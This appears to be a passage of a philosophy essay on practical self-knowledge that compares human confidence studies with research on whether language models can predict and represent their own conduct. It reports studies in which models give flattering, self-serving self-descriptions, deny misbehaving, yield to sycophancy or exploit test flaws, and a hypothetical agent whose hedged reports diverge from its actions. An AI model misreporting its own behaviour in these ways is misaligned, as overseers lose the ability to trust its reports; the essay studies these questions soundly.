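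These examples make it hard to maintain that deliberating agents *cannot* have credences about their options. Liu and Price could compare the woman's prediction to one made by a phone in her pocket, which they don't count as part of the agent because it isn't responsible for her decision. But the woman herself expects to adopt. It is more plausible that her prediction, however confident, can't take the place of her decision.

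*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. Resolutions like the smoker's are harder cases than choices between red wine and white. If she may never consider evidence about what she is likely to do, she has to ignore her past failures when planning how to quit, which would be foolish. She needs that evidence to decide well, but she still has to make the decision herself.

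### Before the choice and during the action

Even if Levi is right, his thesis applies only to what an agent is currently choosing. Ramsey allowed that someone can wonder whether he will manage to keep something up, as he might wonder about another person. Joyce likewise says that an agent may set aside the evidence only about actions she is currently deliberating about. So while Daniel is choosing, he may have no usable credence that he will decide to go, but he can still be 90% confident that he will get there *if* he decides to. Once he has decided, he can combine this with his knowledge of his intention and reach a credence of 0.88 that he will get there.

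The thesis also covers only what an agent can settle by choosing. The copier can choose whether to press hard, but not whether ten legible copies come out. Even while he considers whether to press hard, he can have a credence of 0.3 that doing so would produce them.

This restriction affects a dispute between Levi and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who pointed out that someone might take a bet on his own action and then doubt that he would perform it. Levi answers that taking the bet and performing the action is, by hypothesis, one of the agent's options, and that an agent must be sure of carrying out any option he chooses. But when Professor Procrastinate accepts an invitation to write a review, he can't be sure that he will write it. In Levi's strict sense, he can choose whether to accept the invitation but can't yet choose to write the review, so the betting argument doesn't rule out his thinking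 that he probably won't write it.

While the painter is at work he isn't choosing whether to paint, so the thesis doesn't affect his knowledge that he is painting the shutters green or his credence of 0.7 that he will finish by nightfall. At five o'clock he may feel tired and ask himself, still painting, whether to carry on until dark. He still knows that he is painting, but if Levi is right, the painter has no usable credence that he will finish, or that he will return the ladder tonight, until he makes up his mind. He also can't believe outright that he will carry on until dark, because the weak thesis requires him to treat stopping early as a serious possibility.

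## Measured confidence about one's own conduct in people and language models

The painter's 70% and the copier's 30% come from imaginary cases. Psychologists and computer scientists collect real figures by asking people, and now language models, how confident they are about their own performance and then checking what happened. Even if these figures are accurate, they may rest only on information that a bystander also has.

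### Calibration, discrimination and the coach

Suppose Emma, the basketball player, takes 100 shots, states her confidence before each, and scores 40 times. Her reports are well calibrated if shots she rates at 40% go in about 40% of the time. They discriminate well if she is more confident before shots that go in than before shots that miss.

Researchers usually report three scores. To compute the expected calibration error, they group the reports by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for both. The third score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher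 confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Emma's reports | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% before every shot | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% before each hit, 80% before each miss | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1 |

In the first row, Emma is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which shots are more likely to go in. Her coach, who has kept the same tally, could write down 40% before every shot and score exactly as well. Good discrimination doesn't prove that she has special knowledge either. She may be less confident when a defender is close, but the coach can see the defender too. Doing better than an observer with the same records and view would be evidence that she has special knowledge.

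Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, made a similar comparison with 48 women, using a listening task rather than a movement task. Each woman judged which of two tones was higher and rated her confidence. Her ratings separated her right answers from her wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A partner who sat beside her, heard the same tones and guessed how confident she was scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 when the partner couldn't hear the tones, and was the same when women watched silent videos of themselves. So doing the task gave no detectable advantage over watching someone else do it with the same information. This may not hold for movement, because a partner who hears the tones can do the task herself but can't feel where another person's hand is.

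### Confidence in one's own movements

In *Performance monitoring for sensorimotor confidence*, Locke, Mamassian and Landy (2020) asked 13 people to use a computer mouse to follow an invisible moving target, whose position they had to infer from a flickering cloud of dots. After ten seconds, they said whether they had tracked it better or worse than their own average. They were right on about 64% of trials. A trial that a person rated "better" had a 0.68 chance of really being better than one they rated "worse".

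People might have managed this by noticing how hard each trial looked, since a larger cloud makes the target harder to follow. So Locke and colleagues ran a second experiment, with seven people, keeping the difficulty constant and varying only the length of the trials. The AUROC was again 0.68. In both experiments, errors in the last few seconds influenced people's verdicts more than earlier errors did. That makes sense if they were tracking their errors and forgetting some, but not if they were judging difficulty. However, they could see the cursor throughout, so someone else watching the screen might have done as well. The experiments can't separate what people saw from what they felt or from their knowledge of their own motor commands.

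In *Feeling lucky?* (Fassold, Locke and Landy, 2023), sixteen people reached for a target with a stylus, under a mirror that hid their hand. After two of every three reaches, they saw where the stylus had landed. After the third, they saw nothing and instead set the size of a circle around the target. They earned points if the circle enclosed the landing point, and more points for a smaller circle, so a small circle expressed high confidence. On average they missed the target by about 21 mm and set a circle with a radius of about 27 mm, which enclosed the landing point 75% of the time.

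They had two things to go on: how accurate their reaches usually were, and where the hand felt as though it had landed this time. The best estimate of the landing point combines the two according to their reliability. If σₘ is the spread of a person's reaches around the target, and σₚ is the error in their sense of where the hand is, the felt position should get a weight of

(1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₘ²)

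In a preliminary task these averaged about 23 mm and 42 mm, which gives a weight of 0.23. If the hand felt as though it had landed 40 mm left of the target, the best guess would be that it had landed only about 9 mm left.

Fassold and colleagues then asked which sources each person's circles reflected. Past experience alone best fit the circles of ten of the 16 people, felt position alone fit one, and a combination of both fit five. The people who combined the two generally had a more precise sense of where their hand was. Those who relied on past experience alone lost few points by ignoring felt position. In a simulation of someone with a poor sense of hand position, using past experience alone earned 90% as many points as using both.

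The fit is only approximate, since three of the ten still tended to set larger circles after larger errors. But if the fit is roughly right, most of these people expressed a confidence in their own reach that anyone who knew their record could have expressed. They were in much the same position as Setiya's patient after the nurse told him his fist had closed 97 times in 100. The remaining six were using something a spectator didn't have.

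All ten people still knew that what they were doing was reaching for the target. They were unsure only where their hand had landed. The circles measure confidence in how well an action turned out, and even a firm defender of practical knowledge can accept that people need evidence about that.

Later experiments also found that people differ in what they base their confidence on. In *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation*, 16 people had to correct their reaches for a distorted display. Some again relied on past errors and ignored the felt position of the hand, and those who sensed that position more reliably were more likely to use it. In *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, Evans, Taylor and Landy (2025) made people's reaches shift without their intending to change them. Participants saw a cursor move up to 10 degrees to one side of the target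 regardless of where their hand went, and they knew to ignore it. Every participant's reaches still drifted the opposite way. Their confidence varied with the shift in only about half of the cases, so a person's movements can change while their confidence in them stays the same.

Confidence about a movement may also be separate from confidence about its result. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) had 40 people throw a virtual ball twice and altered what they saw on one of the throws. In one condition they altered the image of the throwing movement, and in the other they altered the flight of the ball. Participants chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence in that choice. On average, their confidence was about equally informative in the two conditions. But how informative a person's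 confidence was about the movement did not reliably predict how informative it was about the ball. Charalampaki and colleagues cautiously suggest that people monitor the two by different processes.

### Three measures of a model's confidence

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with further training. Suppose that a researcher asks a model whether it will finish a certain task. There are three common ways to measure its confidence:

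- **Stated percentage.** The researcher asks for a number, and the model writes "90%".
- **Token probability.** The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher reads off the figure for "Yes", which might be 0.6.
- **Agreement across samples.** The researcher asks the same question many times, with the program choosing among likely tokens at random, and counts how often the answer is "Yes".

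Different measures of a language model's confidence can give different results. A stated percentage is generated text, so a model can write "90%" even if it gave "Yes" a probability of only 0.6. Token probabilities can depend on wording, because a model that might answer either "Yes" or "Certainly" divides its probability between two ways of saying the same thing. For a one-word answer, agreement across many samples comes close to the token probability. If the model first reasons at length, however, different samples may reach different conclusions, even though the model gives the final "Yes" or "No" in each sample a probability near 1.

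The accuracy of a model's confidence estimate also depends on when it is asked. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give their confidence as a percentage before trying to solve a problem and again afterwards. On mathematics problems, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. On logic puzzles, the second estimate was worse, with calibration error rising from 0.34 to 0.47. Where the second estimate is better, this may be only because the model now has an answer to assess, and another model could assess the same answer.

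### What a model's description of itself predicts

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, included the comparison with an observer in their study design. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the leading models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behavior such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking a company's policies and exploiting flaws in a test.

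Each evaluation consisted of many conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model behaved in a certain way in each. In the test of sycophancy, for example, a condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. They then correlated predictions of these rates with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted rates rose exactly in line with the measured ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. Because the measured rates include some chance variation, even a perfect predictor would fall short of 1. They estimated the highest achievable correlation for each model and evaluation, and left out cases with too little reliable variation to predict.

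Where all models behave alike, a model has nothing distinctive to know about itself. To find out how much there was to know, Blandfort and Pawar correlated each model's rates with the average rates of the other models. If that correlation is r and the ceiling is c, the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)²

For example, if r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.21. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for a test of ability to about 0.97 for following policies as an agent. The ability estimate is low because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. All the estimates are rough because they depend on which other models are compared. Some of the variation may also be impossible for any model to report.

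The next table gives the average correlations between predicted and measured rates. The outside analyst was a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the predictor saw | Model on itself | Same model on AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
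| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

When a model had only a description to go on, its predictions about itself were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. More information helped, but it helped other predictors at least as much, and the analyst made better use of a model's record than the model did. When models could see the exact questions, it made no reliable difference whether they answered about themselves or about "capable AI agents in general". The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with its own at 0.53.

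The 0.35 figure for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is. Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, so the average would probably be more accurate than a single model's answers about anything. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and with another model's behaviour. These correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so a model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour.

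If models know anything special about themselves, it should show up where they differ most from one another. In the two evaluations of agents following policies, predictions about the model itself did better (0.11 and 0.22) than predictions about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But the averaged answers of other models did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). The model also saw only how a task began, so it had to forecast a long interaction.

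Blandfort and Pawar found that, after they allowed for the other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with its own rates. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or good general judgement about particular questions that the average missed.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower when describing themselves than when describing AI agents in general. In one safety test, they flatly denied misbehaving and gave the same denial for any other model named in the question, but their answers about AI agents in general varied. Some of the failure may therefore be reluctance rather than ignorance, and Blandfort and Pawar can't fully separate the two.

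There was no clear evidence that the leading models had better self-knowledge than the small ones, though a modest improvement remains possible. Four models were also trained on records of their own behaviour. They learned to predict the kind of behaviour in those records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. A second round of training would cause the same problem.

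These results concern tendencies, such as how often a model gives up correct answers. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist may similarly have to consult his record to say how often he rides past the bookshop, and his wife may remember it better than he does. He could still know without any record that he is now cycling home. Likewise, a model that doesn't know its tendencies may still be able to represent what it is doing at the moment. But because it doesn't know them, a statement such as "I would never do that" is poor evidence about the particular model that produced it.

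### Training an agent to forecast its success

The painter who puts his chance of finishing at 70% is making a forecast partway through a task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to make such forecasts. The model acted as an agent in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), text games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step it chose an action and then stated, from 0 to 100, how likely the whole attempt was to succeed.

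The training rewarded accurate forecasts after the outcome was known. In the basic version, the reward for stating a confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success can expect 0.79 for stating 30% but only 0.43 for stating 90%, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

High scores on such a test can be misleading. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an agent could score well just by becoming less confident with each step. It could also score well by recognising easy tasks, without knowing how the current attempt was going. Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, and compared successful and failed attempts at the *same* task.

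In the first round of training, on recorded attempts, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from near chance to 0.68 for the household tasks, 0.72 for the text games and 0.85 for shopping. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the agent's confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so training had added some information beyond them.

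When the agent learned from its own live attempts at household tasks, its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the form of the reward. Its calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent becoming less confident overall. Its average confidence fell from about 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

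The agent had mainly learned which household tasks it would fail. It didn't become reliably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, where its AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In the text games it did improve at this, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. A coach with good records would also know which tasks are hard. The gain in the text games is more interesting because it concerns the attempt under way. At the first step, though, the agent states its confidence after choosing an action, so another model that read the same action might have forecast the result just as well. Hathidara compares the agent's forecasts with simpler signals, not with another model's forecasts.

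One of these signals was token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Before the training on recorded attempts, low entropy predicted success better than the stated percentages did in all three environments. Afterwards the percentages predicted it better, scoring 0.85 against 0.43 for entropy in the shopping environment. So the three measures of confidence disagree, and training can change which of them predicts success better.

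### Evidence of some access to themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, also compared a model's self-predictions with an observer's, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained one model to predict features of its own response to a prompt, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model to predict the first from the first model's actual responses. The first model's predictions were still more accurate. It also continued to predict itself accurately after they deliberately changed its behaviour, though the method worked only for simple tasks.

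This conflicts with *Strangers to Themselves* less than it seems to. Binder and colleagues asked models about their response to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts. A model could answer the first kind of question by working out its response and describing it, much as Daniel says whether he will be at the wedding by deciding whether to go. To answer the second kind this way, it would have to work through a large number of cases. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on single prompts, the models got better at predicting single responses but not at predicting rates. The two teams do disagree about how good the observer has to be. Blandfort and Pawar think that a second model trained on a limited set of examples is too weak a comparison, and that other models' measured behaviour provides a stronger one.

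The conflict with *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) is sharper, because that paper is about general tendencies. Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices or of insecure code, without describing what the examples had in common. The models could then describe the tendency, and one that had learned to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. A fixed picture of how AI assistants behave wouldn't explain this, since the models' descriptions changed with their behaviour.

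Both results could still be right. Training a model to take risks creates a large, uniform change, and the model only has to report that the change is there. Ranking dozens of situations by how often the model will misbehave in each requires much more detailed knowledge. It also matters whether the new description is specific to the model. If a model that has learned to take risks starts describing AI agents in general as equally risk-taking, the training has changed its picture of AI agents, not just of itself.

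Other research alters a model's internal activity directly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, MIT and elsewhere added a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as bread, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At one strength of injection, the model Gemma3-27B reported a thought in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none without one. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They traced the ability to features in the model's earlier layers that respond to the injection and switch off later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No".

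The ability to detect injected thoughts came from later training. Before that training, the same model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Afterwards, it reported something that nobody could have learned by reading the conversation. None of the studies of self-prediction shows this as directly. But the experimenters put the injected pattern there, and it isn't something the model is doing or is about to do. A model could detect an injected thought such as "bread" every time and still be unable to predict how often it gives up a correct answer when a user objects.

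## Whether a language model's graded reports are self-representation

A model in the middle of a task resembles the painter more closely than a model detecting an injected thought does. Suppose a company sets a language model agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent copies the records in batches and will delete the old copy when it has finished. Halfway through, an engineer asks what it is doing, and it replies that it is "85% confident that I am completing this without data loss". However often she asks, it never says outright that it is completing the move without data loss.

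The hedge alone doesn't set the agent apart from people. Completing a move without data loss is like finishing a bowl of soup, because each description is true only if things turn out that way. The agent might say flatly that it is moving the database, just as the painter says he is painting the shutters even though he doubts he will finish. But the company asked for a move without data loss, so the engineer wants to know whether the agent represents itself as moving the database without losing data.

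### Whether "85%" expresses a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. They take a credence to be a state that helps to explain behaviour, as a person's confidence does, and not just a number that an observer could use to summarise a pattern of choices. They think it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that if models do have them, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

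If the engineer went back to the same point and asked the agent again, it might give a different number, such as 95%. She could ask 100 times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends partly on her settings, including the temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours more likely tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the agent would write "85" in 60% of runs and "95" in the other 40%. At a temperature of 0.5 it would write "85" in 69% of runs, and at 2 in 55%. It is hard to believe that changing this setting changes the agent's confidence.

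Keeling and Street suggest avoiding the distortion by sampling from all the tokens at the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers match a credence. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret, because a model might give "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of confidence.

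Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a model's internal activity and work out whether the model represents a sentence as true. On their proposal, the state that a probe finds is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards. For the database agent, these would come to the following:

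- **Accuracy.** The state is usually right about things the agent should be able to get right, such as whether the last batch arrived.
- **Coherence.** A confidence of 0.85 in no loss goes with 0.15 in some loss, however the engineer words the question.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state works for databases, geography and other subjects.
- **Use.** The agent draws on the state in working out what to do.

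A probe can look successful without meeting these standards. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not" to one set of test sentences, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

Several teams have tested the standard of use by comparing the probabilities a model states with the choices it makes, and the earlier results were discouraging. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal et al., 2025) found that models placed bets that didn't fit their stated confidence, and that better calibration didn't guarantee better consistency. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A sensible agent with a fixed credence should decline to answer more often as the penalty rises,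 but the models didn't.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, separately, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the condition, the decision should carry no further information about whether the patient has it. The decisions did carry some, but only a little for the strongest models.

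Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of up to 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the most capable models, it ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers correctly. One stated percentage provided over 90% of that predictive power. So it is reasonable to treat a strong model's "85%" about a patient as expressing something like a credence.

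It is less clear what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the four models without step-by-step reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of the ratings that matched the token probabilities. What remained still predicted the decision (0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In one model, Gemma 4, altering the internal activity associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

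If the database agent is similar, its 85% partly expresses how ready it is to stand by its work. That readiness would influence its behaviour, as a credence should, but would be a poor indication of whether any records are missing. Kumaran's models were standing by an answer they had already given, and Smolin and Wilder asked about single decisions concerning patients, players and experiments. Neither study shows that a model has a credence about a long task it is still carrying out.

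In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, an agent's report of "85%" expresses nothing, so it can't represent the agent's own state. But their argument concerns only the agent's words, and the agent might still have an internal state that tracks the move and affects its commands. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such states exist. On their view, a model trained on Othello represents the position on the board and doesn't merely predict the next move in a list.

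### Four tests for the database agent

A credence about the move isn't necessarily a self-representation, because the engineer could have the same credence. The agent's state would play the role of the painter's practical knowledge only if it were about the agent's own conduct, came from its deciding, helped to correct the action and were available for further planning. Researchers could test each of these conditions.

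They could test whether the state is about the agent's own conduct by running two copies of the agent on two similar databases, giving each copy both logs, and damaging a batch in one run. Both copies would then have read about the damage, but if each represents its own run as its own, only the copy with the damaged batch should lose confidence in what it is doing and make repairs. A general forecast about database moves wouldn't distinguish the two runs.

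Many confidence scores would fail this test because they are about some other agent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 programming tasks and a second agent, running on the same model, estimate the first agent's chance of success before, during and after each attempt. Before an attempt, the second agent could read only the task and the existing code. Later it could also read what the first agent had done. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the second agent gave finished work an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded. Even an accurate estimate of this kind would be about another agent's success, like the coach's estimate of Emma's shot.

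What counts as "the agent" also matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So the agent in question is a particular run of the model, including its reasoning so far, rather than the model in general.

Hieronymi argues that evidence supports a prediction, while reasons for acting support a decision. This distinction can be used to test whether the state comes from deciding. Suppose the agent can either copy the records to an empty server or convert them in place, and it has good reason to copy them. The researchers tell it that 80% of agents choose to convert in place, then ask how confident it is that it will copy. Its confidence should move towards 20% if it is a forecast, but should hardly change if it comes from having decided what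 to do.

The researchers should also give the same text to a second model and ask it what the agent will do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains why, using an earlier experiment in which a model correctly reported its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. A different model could work out the setting from the same sentence just as well, so the first model's report need not have come from introspection.

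There is some evidence that a model's choice can settle before its text reveals it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid to fetch a key and open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Typically, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later. During that interval, a report that drew on the settled choice could be more accurate than an observer's prediction, but Okcu and colleagues did not test whether the model could report the choice.

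Anscombe's shopper suggests testing how the agent responds when its action goes off course. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, contrasts the detective, who corrects a mismatch by changing his list, with the shopper, who corrects it by changing what is in the basket. Suppose the researchers secretly delete 1,000 records from the new server. If the agent lowers its figure to 20% and carries on copying, its report works like the detective's list, but if it stops, finds the gap and recopies the missing records, it is behaving like the shopper.

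A simple script that counts records and recopies any that are missing would also pass, and it has no view of what it is doing. So the researchers would need to show that the state behind the report produces the repairs, by altering that state and seeing whether the repairs stop. Okcu and colleagues show that such a link can fail. In three of their cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved towards the wall anyway. Inserting reasoning from another decision could redirect its moves, but changing its internal activity had limited effect, even where probes could read the relevant information.

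Doubt also has to arise at the right time. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence estimates usually fell during an attempt (in 97% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5), but by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. An agent that paused for repairs whenever its confidence fell like this would interrupt successful attempts about as often as failing ones.

The remaining test concerns planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles for intentions, following Bratman and the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An agent that intends to do something has to work out how to do it, and it rules out plans that would conflict with it. So the engineer could, without mentioning the move, ask the database agent to schedule the evening's other work. The agent should refuse to restart the new server at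 five o'clock if it will still be copying then, and it should schedule the customer announcement for after it expects to finish. If she then cancels the move, both restrictions should disappear.

An agent can hold the premise it plans on with more or less confidence. If it plans on an 85% chance of success, it might schedule the announcement but keep the old copy for another day. What it does with the old copy helps show how seriously to take the 85% figure.

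### When the agent hedges but plans as if the move were settled

Suppose that keeping the old server for a day costs $100 and that permanently losing the records would cost $10,000. At 85% confidence, deleting the old copy at once saves $100 but carries an expected loss of

0.15 × $10,000 = $1,500

Deleting the old copy makes sense only if the agent is more than 99% confident that every record has arrived. If the agent reports 85% and deletes the copy anyway, then either 85% isn't the credence it acts on or it is acting badly on that credence.

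Training could produce such a mismatch. Developers may reward a model for cautious wording, or for figures that turn out to be calibrated. As Keeling and Street note, a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Models' stated confidence has more often been too high than too low. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a review which found that stated confidence was less reliable than the confidence implicit in models' token probabilities, and more prone to overconfidence. Whether reports are calibrated or overconfident, their style can change separately from whatever guides the agent.

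The engineer could test for this by telling the agent to avoid percentages and write plainly. If the agent then says it is completing the move without data loss but issues the same commands as before, the hedge was only a way of writing. If it also stops checking batches and keeping backups, the hedge was connected to its caution.

An agent with an idle hedge may not believe outright that the move is succeeding. It might only be relying on success, in Alonso's sense, because of what it stands to gain. To test this, the researchers could offer a large benefit for finishing early and leave the evidence unchanged. If the agent takes success for granted only when the benefit is large, that suggests reliance.

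If the model deletes the old copy regardless of the costs and the evidence, a simpler explanation is that deletion may just be the last step in the examples of database moves it was trained on. In that case, the model may act as if it had settled whether to delete the copy without ever having done so. Wang and colleagues' finding that models failed to adjust to penalties makes this explanation a serious possibility.

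### The same report under five accounts

The main accounts of belief and intention disagree about what the report shows, partly because they look at different things.

| Account | Verdict on the 85% report | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold view | Belief if the threshold is 0.85 or lower | The number |
| Strong cognitivism | Not enough for an intention unless the agent also believes outright that it will succeed | The state's role and source |
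| Partial doxasticism | Enough confidence for an intention, but possibly only a forecast | Mainly the state's role |
| Probabilistic knowledge | Knowledge if it fits the real likelihood and could not easily have been wrong | The number's accuracy and the reliability of its source |
| Inferential account | Self-knowledge if the agent infers it from knowing its own intention | The state's source |

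On the threshold view, belief is credence above some threshold. Suppose the agent's stated confidence of 85% is its credence that it is completing the move without data loss. Then it believes this if the threshold is 0.8, even though it never says so outright, but not if the threshold is 0.9. An engineer with the same credence about the agent's move would have the same belief, so the view doesn't determine whether the agent's state is a *self*-representation. And if Kumaran is right that stated confidence largely expresses readiness to commit, 85% may not be the figure to compare with the threshold.

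Strong cognitivism identifies an intention with an outright belief that rests on practical reasoning. A credence of 0.85, or even 0.99, isn't such a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that the agent believes outright that it will complete the move without loss *if the network holds*. That would be reasonable if the network were the agent's only worry. But if the agent might also skip a check, the belief would have to be conditional on the agent making no mistakes, which would make it as uninformative as Isaac's belief about his free throw. An agent that decides to move the records and plans everything else around their safe arrival might still have the belief that strong cognitivism requires, whatever percentage it writes.

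Partial doxasticism requires only some credence that one will succeed. The agent meets this requirement, since its credence of 0.85 is above even the highest minimum that Alonso considers. But a program that merely monitors the move could have the same credence without intending anything. The verdict therefore depends on whether the credence belongs to a state that directs the agent's commands. On Setiya's version, it can also depend on where the credence comes from, because he asks whether the agent is more confident than it would have been without the intention.

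If Moss is right that credences can be knowledge, the agent may know how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the chance of completing the move without loss is really 60%. Then the agent's credence of 85% is not true in Moss's sense, although the agent could still know that it is more likely than not to succeed. If agents are as overconfident as Kaddour and colleagues found, they would rarely know the exact figure. A reliable record of past moves could be a good enough source of this knowledge, so the monitoring program might also know how likely the agent is to succeed.

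The inferential account suits the agent best. On this account, people work out what they are doing from what they intend and how reliably they carry out their intentions. Suppose the agent has decided to check every batch. It is 95% confident that it will do so, and it puts the chance of no data loss at 88% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Its credence in success should then be

(0.95 × 0.88) + (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.85

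An agent that reached its figure this way would report exactly the confidence the account predicts. Of the three figures, only the 95% concerns something the agent can settle by deciding, because the other two depend on disks and networks.

Inferentialists would still have to explain how the agent knows that it has decided to check every batch. It might find out by reading its own earlier reasoning, which the engineer could read too. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), use a modest notion of introspection that allows for this. On their view, people can also interpret their own behaviour with the understanding they use to interpret one another. An agent that interpreted its own log would have a kind of self-knowledge, but it would have no advantage over a careful engineer unless it could tell what it had decided before the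 log showed it.

Campbell's view makes the figure even less important. If practical knowledge consists in an intention, the 85% is an ordinary estimate of how things will turn out. The agent's self-knowledge would depend on whether it intends to move the records safely and is doing so.

### Agency and moral status

Some philosophers connect agency with moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. In *Once more without feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral status even if nothing can be good or bad for it. Mogensen grants that, on some plausible views, autonomy requires consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report by Jeff Sebo, David Chalmers and others, also treats sophisticated planning and the pursuit of goals as a possible route to moral consideration.

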